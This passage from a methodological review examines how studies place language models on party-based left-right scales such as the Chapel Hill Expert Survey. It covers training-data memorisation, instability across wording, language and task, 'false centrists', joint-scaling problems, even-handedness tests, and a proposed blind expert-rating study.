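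Most of the errors overstated how much priority a party gave an issue. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72 per cent of cases, while the manifestos justified this in 34 per cent. Because the models overrated most parties, they often still ranked them in the right order. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels in the prompt, exact placement rose to 95.6 per cent, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts.

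These results are only indirect evidence of how well models know CHES positions. They concern how much a party writes about an issue rather than its position on it, and they use manifesto data from two countries outside the European survey. Models may be better at placing parties on a left-right scale than at estimating how much they write about an issue, because journalists often describe parties as centre-left or far right, while texts rarely mention the percentage of a manifesto devoted to welfare.

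If the same weakness applies to left-right positions, it would affect the nearest-party rule, which requires distances. For example, a model at 6 is closer to a party at 4 than to one at 9. A model that can only rank the two parties from left to right cannot work this out, and if it places the right-wing party at 7, it will choose that party. Its position would look further right than it is. The pairwise test by Di Leo and colleagues would not reveal the problem, because the model would still order the parties correctly.

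### Knowing, preferring and having a position

A model's knowledge of parties, its preferences among them, and any policy positions of its own are separate things. A political scientist, for example, can place every German party on a scale without supporting any of them. Pairwise comparisons test knowledge, and virtual elections test preference. Questionnaires and parliamentary motions come closest to testing policy positions, because a model can judge a Danish tax proposal without knowing any Danish parties.

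A model may choose a party because it misplaces that party on the left-right scale. GPT-3.5 placed the 2009 position of Bulgaria's Movement for Rights and Freedoms far to the left, while experts gave it 4.27, just left of centre. If GPT-3.5 voted for the party because it classed the party as radical, the CHES score would make the model look moderate. Researchers could detect such cases by asking the model to place each party, in a separate session from the vote, and comparing its placements with the CHES scores.

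A model may also favour or reject a party for reasons other than policy. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped supporting motions when Chen and colleagues attributed them to the PVV. In a CHES score, such an attitude would appear as a position on taxes or immigration that the model may not hold.

### When the survey is in the training data

If a model learned CHES scores in training, testing its knowledge against CHES is partly circular. This matters less when researchers use CHES only to interpret votes, because a model that had memorised every score would at least have information about the positions of the parties it chose. It becomes a serious problem when researchers treat two results from the same model as independent. If a model places itself at 4 and then votes for parties that average 4, the second result doesn't necessarily confirm the first, because the model may have picked parties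 whose published scores matched its first answer.

Di Leo and colleagues looked for the survey in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Across 103 releases, most links to CHES data files led to redirects or error messages, and the few archived files contained mainly documentation. However, the search covered only data files, not the ordinary web pages where articles and reports also print party scores. Developers of commercial models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check it directly.

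Errors in published data can also help show whether a model is reproducing that data. The manifesto dataset gives the Greek Communist Party a score of 70.59 on a scale from −100 (left) to 100 (right), probably because of a typing mistake. The voter dataset puts Austria's Freedom Party at 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is left of centre. GPT-3.5 placed the Greek party on the left and the Austrian party on the right, so it was not simply reproducing those datasets. Researchers could run the same check on CHES using the Flemish Christian Democrats' GAL-TAN score, which the survey team later corrected. A model that gave the uncorrected score would very likely have learned it from the data.

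Denney and DiGiuseppe compared parties that CHES covers with parties it leaves out, using manifesto scores as the benchmark for both. JEV's scale correlated with those scores at 0.62 for covered parties and 0.47 for the others. Memorised CHES scores would produce this gap, but it could also arise if the model knows less about politics in countries that CHES did not survey that year. Most of the parties without a CHES score came from those countries.

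Masking party names is a more direct remedy. Benoit and colleagues removed the names from their summaries, and GPT-4o's new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. This shows that the scoring step did not depend on names. Names could still have affected the summaries, because the models that wrote them had read the full manifestos with the names included. A stricter test would mask the manifestos too, ask the model to guess each party, and keep only the texts whose party it failed to identify. Researchers could also put one party's programme under another party's name. If the model's placement followed the name, the model would be relying on what it had already learned about the named party.

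Scores published after a model's training avoid the problem of memorised answers. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and its scale correlated at about 0.5 with manifesto scores from later elections, which is within its usual range for manifestos. Di Leo and colleagues could not repeat this test with CHES, which had no later wave at the time. The 2024 wave now makes the test possible. Experts answered it in the last three months of 2024, after the training data ended for both the GPT-4o version in the appendix (October 2023) and Llama 3.1 (December 2023).

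Even then, a model could do well by repeating a party's 2019 score, since most parties move little in five years. New parties have no earlier score to repeat, so Germany's BSW, founded in January 2024, would be a good test for both models. Given only the party's name, they would have to infer its position from information about its founder, Sahra Wagenknecht, so researchers should also give them the party's programme with the name removed.

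None of these remedies corrects for biases that models and experts share. Both learn about parties from the news, and Di Leo and colleagues suggest that they may rely on similar cues and biases. If both exaggerate how extreme radical right parties are, they will also agree about a new one. Politicians' placements of themselves would be a more independent benchmark.

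## Whether a scale built for parties can measure a model

A model could know every party's position and still have no position of its own. CHES scores work for parties because researchers can mostly assume that parties behave consistently. A party that opposes a tax rise in its manifesto usually opposes it in parliament too, and its voters would notice if it did not.

Rovny and colleagues write that CHES treats placing parties as a measurement problem within "a clear psychometric framework", which research with language models does not yet have. Their criticism concerns studies that use models to estimate party positions, but it applies even more to studies of models' own leanings, which have no accepted benchmark to check their results against.

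Such a framework would have to set out when a model's 4 means the same as a party's 4. The model's stance must hold when someone asks about the same policies in a different way. Answers must relate to ideology in the same way for models as for parties, so that a Yes to a given motion is equally good evidence of left-wing views from either. The model's opinions must also cluster roughly as parties' opinions do, because one number can only summarise opinions that tend to go together. Parties meet these conditions imperfectly, but well enough for CHES scores to match what voters and MPs report.

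### The same models on a questionnaire and a ballot

The best evidence on stability comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* tested models on Swiss politics in two ways. First, 66 models answered the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire on a four-point scale from Yes to No. Second, nine leading models read official summaries of 48 referendum proposals from March 2021 to March 2026 and voted Yes or No. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time, leaving eight models to compare.

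The questionnaire placed all 66 models close together, to the left of the average member of parliament. Their answers were generally closest to those of the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens, and furthest from those of the right-wing Swiss People's Party. They were clearly to the left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media.

On the referendums, most of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte or the FDP, two parties of the centre and centre-right. They agreed with Die Mitte 22 percentage points more than with the SP, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the SP 4 points more than with Die Mitte.

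The study summarises each model with a rank correlation between the parties' order from left to right and their agreement with the model. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right, and +1 means it rises. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and all eight models shifted in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to shift either way, the chance of this would be 2 in 256.

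A Social Democrat who follows the party line would be closest to the SP on both the questionnaire and the referendums. The models' closest party depended on the test, so a score from one was a poor guide to the other. The models' left-right order also differed between the tests. The correlation between their positions on the two was −0.25, although with only eight models the true value could easily be 0.5.

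The study's preferred explanation is that referendum proposals are more concrete and involve trade-offs, and that left-wing parties more often recommend change. A model that rejects more proposals because of the trade-offs will agree less with the left, even if its ideology has not changed. This fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, which rejected most proposals from both sides, but it fits the other six models less well because they voted Yes on 45 to 65 per cent of the proposals.

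Models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 referendums. The study argues that memory could not cause the shift to the centre, because knowing an outcome does not determine which party's recommendation a vote will match. But a model that repeated every result would agree most with the parties most often on the winning side, and in Switzerland those tend to be centre parties.

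To check whether the models had memorised outcomes, the study compared referendums before and after each model's release. Command A matched 80 per cent of the earlier outcomes and 75 per cent of the later ones, while Llama 4 Maverick matched 75 and 62.5 per cent. Each model had only eight later referendums, so this check could miss a large effect. Repeating it with referendums held after every model's release would be much more convincing.

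The study also measures agreement differently in each test. On the questionnaire, "rather yes" against "rather no" counts as 75 per cent agreement, while on a referendum Yes against No counts as zero. The study therefore relies on which parties have the highest agreement rather than on how far agreement fell.

In the referendum test, most models gave the same vote 81 to 96 per cent of the time when the study added background or arguments from both sides. But some models' votes depended heavily on the language. Llama 4 Maverick voted Yes on 54 per cent of the proposals in French and 94 per cent in Italian. A researcher who repeats one test in one language can easily overestimate how stable a model is.

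### Wording and task

Earlier work had shown that the form of a question affects a model's answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that many studies had given to models. Most of those studies forced the model to pick one of the listed options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they could respond freely, and that the answers also changed with the method used to force a choice.

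Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, asked whether the quiz itself was part of the problem. They compared it with items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 versions each. Their score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right):

score = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

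Net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. A model with a net agreement of 0.4 on left-wing statements and −0.2 on right-wing ones would score −0.3.

Models trained to follow instructions mostly leaned left on both sets of items. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some of them, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models also ranked differently on the two sets. On the cultural dimension, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.6, so about one in five pairs of models changed order.

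Some of this apparent instability may come from labelling each statement as left or right. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Faulborn and colleagues count these as opposite responses, but many social democrats would accept both statements.

Newer models seem to cope better with rewording. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 models, including several from 2026, on survey questions with reworded instructions. Among the 33 models that answered most questions under every wording, agreement between versions averaged a kappa of about 0.7. Answers can still change with the language used. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found that models generally scored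 higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes in Mandarin than in English. On a scale from 1 to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement that young people need strict discipline was 2.67 in English and 4 in Mandarin.

Changing the task had a larger effect than changing the wording. Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer as an American voter, a member of Congress and a Supreme Court justice, then compared them with real people in each role. As voters, all the models were on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. As members of Congress, they ranged across nearly the whole gap between the two parties.

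Some models moved from one end of the ranking to the other between tasks. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most left-wing models in the voter survey but among the most conservative on bills, while Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. These results support the Swiss finding with more models and in a different country. They also pose a serious problem for anyone comparing two models, because which one is further left may depend on the task.

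### False centrists

A model can give the same answers every time and still get a misleading score. For example, two respondents might answer questions on ten issues, each on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

| Respondent | First five issues | Other five issues | Average | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

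Both score 5, but the mixed respondent holds no centrist views. No party that takes the same position on every issue is a close match for this respondent either. If that position is *p*, the respondent is *p* points away on half the issues and 10 − *p* away on the rest, which averages 5 points for any value of *p*.

If half of a model's positions are at 0 and half at 10, squared distances can make a centrist party look like its best match. The average squared distance is 25 to a party at 5 and 34 to a party at 2 or 8. The Swiss study uses squared differences on its questionnaire, but absolute differences put the parties in nearly the same order, so the squaring did not drive its result.

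Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, makes the same point about voters, and calls people whose left-wing and right-wing views average out to the centre mixed instead of moderate. He offered Americans seven concrete policies, ranging from far left to far right, on each of 12 issues. On a typical issue, about 30 per cent chose one of the two most left-wing policies, but almost nobody's average was that far left. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that most Americans want moderate policies.

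Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models resemble these voters, because their moderate overall scores come from strongly partisan positions that offset each other. To measure inconsistency, they code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then take the variance of a respondent's answers. For answers coded this way, the variance is:

variance = 1 − m²

Here *m* is the respondent's average answer. A variance of 1 means an even split between the two sides, and 0 means every answer is on the same side. We can also use the formula to convert the reported variances into splits.

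| Group and task | Variance | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73 to 27 |
| Strong partisans, survey | 0.61 | 81 to 19 |
| Models, survey | 0.60 | 82 to 18 |
| Models, bills in Congress | 0.66 | 79 to 21 |
| Models, Supreme Court cases | 0.99 | 55 to 45 |

For bills and court cases, the split is between votes matching the usual Republican position and votes matching the usual Democratic one. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as essentially split 50/50 on both, but a variance of 0.66 corresponds to siding with one party about four times in five.

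The variance depends only on the average, so it cannot distinguish a mixed respondent from a moderate one. A moderate who leans slightly left on half the questions and slightly right on the others would also get a variance of 1. Broockman needed seven options per issue to tell the two apart.

The more informative issue-by-issue results give only limited support to the idea of offsetting extremes. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, though, roughly half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 per cent were to the right of the average strong Republican. Most models therefore gave fairly consistent liberal answers on the survey. They may have split almost evenly on court cases only because they failed to identify the conservative side, which the text of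 a case rarely makes obvious.

Grok 4.1 Fast is a better example of false centrism. Aldahoul and colleagues gave it and four other models questions from 883 real political conversations with ChatGPT. Other language models labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral. Grok's liberal share exceeded its conservative share by about 7 points, close to the 6 points for ChatGPT's original answers. But Grok took a side in 34 per cent of its answers, compared with 19 per cent for ChatGPT. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice.

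An average across prompts can mislead in the same way. In Faulborn and colleagues' data, the version of Llama 2 7B without instruction training looked moderately left-wing with one phrasing of the request and strongly right-wing with another, but its overall score was near zero.

The two CHES axes solve part of this problem. If the mixed respondent's left-wing views are all economic and the right-wing views all cultural, the axes give 0 and 10, which is accurate. If the respondent holds both left-wing and right-wing views on each subject, each axis gives 5, which again hides the mixture. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the model with parties on the narrower CHES policy questions and by reporting how much its positions vary around the average.

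### What happened when researchers put voters and legislators on one scale

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they wanted to know whether members of Congress are more extreme than the voters they represent, which requires one scale for both groups. They usually solved this by asking voters how they would vote on real bills, then analysing both groups' answers together.

Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, tested the assumption behind this solution. The standard model gives the probability that person *i* says Yes to question *j* as:

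P(Yes) = Φ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ)

Here *xᵢ* is the person's ideological position, and Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability. The weight βⱼ measures how strongly ideology affects the answer. The ratio αⱼ/βⱼ is the cut point, the position at which someone is equally likely to say Yes or No. Placing voters and legislators on one scale requires α and β to be the same for both groups on the questions they share.

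If the assumption is correct, estimating these values separately for each group should hardly improve the fit. In data on 27 Senate votes, shared estimates correctly classified 81 per cent of senators' votes on the common questions, and separate estimates classified 88 per cent. Data from another study gave almost the same result. Lewis and Tausanovitch conclude that the assumption fails, and that the data allow a wide range of distances between voters and legislators.

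Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warns that the standard method can go wrong and offers a way to check how much the estimates depend on the method's assumptions.

The reasons for the failure also apply to models. Staff brief legislators, who know that a bill on the environment may really be about which districts get the money. A survey respondent sees a short description and makes a quick judgement. A model that votes on parliamentary motions also has only the text, while the parties on which the projection formula is based know the background.

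Suppose parties support a certain kind of spending motion only if they are to the left of 4, because those between 4 and 6 have promised their coalition partners not to. A model has no coalition partners, so it supports these motions if it is to the left of 6. A model at 5 would vote Yes, and the formula would count that vote as evidence that the model is to the left of 4.

If every cut point differed by the same 2 points, the model's votes would look the same as those of a party at 3, and no analysis of the votes could reveal the mistake. The test by Lewis and Tausanovitch detects only differences that vary between questions. For example, it would detect a habit of approving everything, because that raises support for both left-wing and right-wing motions, which moves their cut points in opposite directions.

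Researchers could run this test on the Swiss questionnaire, which 184 politicians and 66 models answered. But the models are so alike that their cut points would be hard to estimate precisely. The leading models from different families agreed with one another 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with 89 per cent for politicians from the same party.

One way around the problem is to build a scale from models alone. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, trained liberal and conservative versions of two small or old models and used them to calibrate 105 questions. They estimated separately how often a model avoids a question and which way it leans when it answers, and found that the ordinary versions often avoided taking a side. This comes closer to the psychometric framework that Rovny and colleagues ask for. But the calibration relies on repeated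 answers from only six models, and a model's position between a liberal and a conservative chatbot does not show which party it resembles.

### The case for scoring models anyway

Like language models, voters have no platform. They don't have to follow a party line, and many hold mixed views, but political scientists still place them on left-right scales. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* places 11,245 people from 18 Latin American countries in one ideological space. It links the countries through people's ratings of leaders known throughout the region, such as Fidel Castro and Barack Obama, and a model could rate the same leaders.

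A score also doesn't require the model to have inner convictions. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as a relatively stable pattern in the positions it expresses, and point out that researchers measure legislators in the same way. Researchers can analyse a senator's votes without knowing what the senator privately believes. On this view, "the model leans left" describes how the model answers, and can be true even if the model believes nothing.

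Models' answers also seem to follow a real pattern that a scale could describe. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three model families before and after instruction training. Before this training, the models were mostly near the centre and at least as inconsistent as the median voter. Afterwards, they were close to strong Democrats and about as consistent as strong partisans. Faulborn and colleagues found a similar shift to the left with different questions and mostly different models, so the shift is unlikely to be an accident of one test.

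This defence works well for modest claims. A researcher can safely say that one model gave the SP's answer more often than another on a particular questionnaire with a particular prompt, because this compares only behaviour and doesn't require a theory of what a model is.

It gives much weaker support to a general claim, such as "this model is a 4". Researchers can compare a voter's survey answers with how that person later votes, but a model has no single occasion that counts as its real vote. Aldahoul and colleagues say that each model has a family of response patterns, which depend on its role and instructions, and Ricciuti's ignorant persona showed how far one sentence can move the result. The nearest equivalent to a real vote is probably a large sample of ordinary conversations.

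Researchers can rank voters who answered the same questions against each other, but Lewis and Tausanovitch found that the distance between voters and legislators was much less certain. Likewise, we can learn more from comparing two models on the same test than from measuring the distance between a model and a party. Even the comparison between models may not hold on another test, as with GLM 5 Turbo.

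### Measures that need no position

For some purposes, a researcher does not need to place the model on a left-right scale. Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of even-handedness in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A language model then grades whether the two answers show equal effort and acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. OpenAI's test uses questions that range from neutral to strongly slanted in either direction, and checks the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side.

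These tests measure something different from a CHES-based score. A model could vote for the Greens every time and still write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax. Another model could score exactly 5 while treating the two sides unequally on every topic, if it favours the left on half of the topics and the right on the other half. To detect this, a researcher must average the absolute size of the gap between the two sides on each topic, because gaps in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out.

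Even-handedness may also matter more to users than a model's measured position. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals with models for three minutes. When the models behaved naturally, people did not move detectably towards the models' measured positions, although the researchers had chosen the models with the most liberal and most conservative positions on each topic. Instructing the models to argue for one side increased the effect by about 11 percentage points. Such short conversations do not rule out a slower influence over months of use.

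Tests of even-handedness still rely on political judgements, because someone has to decide which requests are mirror images, which is often difficult. Faulborn and colleagues paired a statement in favour of a strong leader who ignores parliament with one in favour of a leader who works with it, but few mainstream politicians would oppose the second. Equal treatment can also be wrong when the evidence clearly favours one side. Pairs that contrast liberals with conservatives cannot show whether a model treats a Christian democrat and a radical right voter alike. CHES scores could help by identifying parties equally far from the centre on a given issue.

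### A blind test by experts

CHES experts have never rated a model's answers the way they rate parties. A study in which they did, such as the one proposed below, could settle more than another virtual election.

Researchers would choose about 20 policy questions on the subjects covered by the economic and GAL-TAN scales. They would collect a model's free-text answers under several neutral prompts and take parties' answers to the same questions from manifestos and voting advice applications. An editor would remove names and slogans and rewrite all the answers in one plain style. Each expert would then place a set of unlabelled model and party profiles on the CHES scales, or say that a profile cannot be placed.

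The set would also include the anchoring vignettes that CHES already uses. *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* used vignettes to adjust Americans' ratings of politicians and found that most of the variation did not come from differences in scale use. Two artificial profiles would be useful as well, one that supports every proposal and one that mixes far-left and far-right answers.

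The disguised parties would show whether the method works. Suppose parties with CHES scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 receive blind scores of 3, 4.2, 5.4 and 6.6. The order is right but the distances are too small, perhaps because manifestos sound more moderate than the parties are. A blind score of 4.8 for a model would then correspond to a CHES score of 5. If the disguised parties came out in the wrong order, experts would need more than written answers to place a party or a model, and the model's score would mean little.

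Disagreement among the experts would be just as informative. If they differed by about 1 point on the parties and 3 points on the model, the scale would not suit the model, whatever its average rating. If they agreed on the model's economic position but not on its general left-right position, that would suggest the model combines views in an unusual way. Researchers could test whether the placements are stable by repeating the exercise with different questions and with the model's votes on real proposals.

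The closest existing study is Aldahoul and colleagues' analysis of ChatGPT conversations, in which the raters also saw unlabelled answers. But the raters were three language models, and they used only three categories and had no party answers or vignettes for comparison. Their agreement was modest, with an average kappa of 0.38. Human experts might agree more, or they might find that a balanced, cautious answer has no clear place between left and right.

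A blind test would also have limits. Experts may recognise a chatbot's habit of presenting both sides, even in edited answers, so researchers should ask them to guess which profiles came from models. The correction from blind scores to CHES scores also assumes that written answers relate to ideology in the same way for models and parties, which is the assumption that failed for voters and legislators. The experts would rate only the answers they read, so a new prompt or model version would require a new panel.
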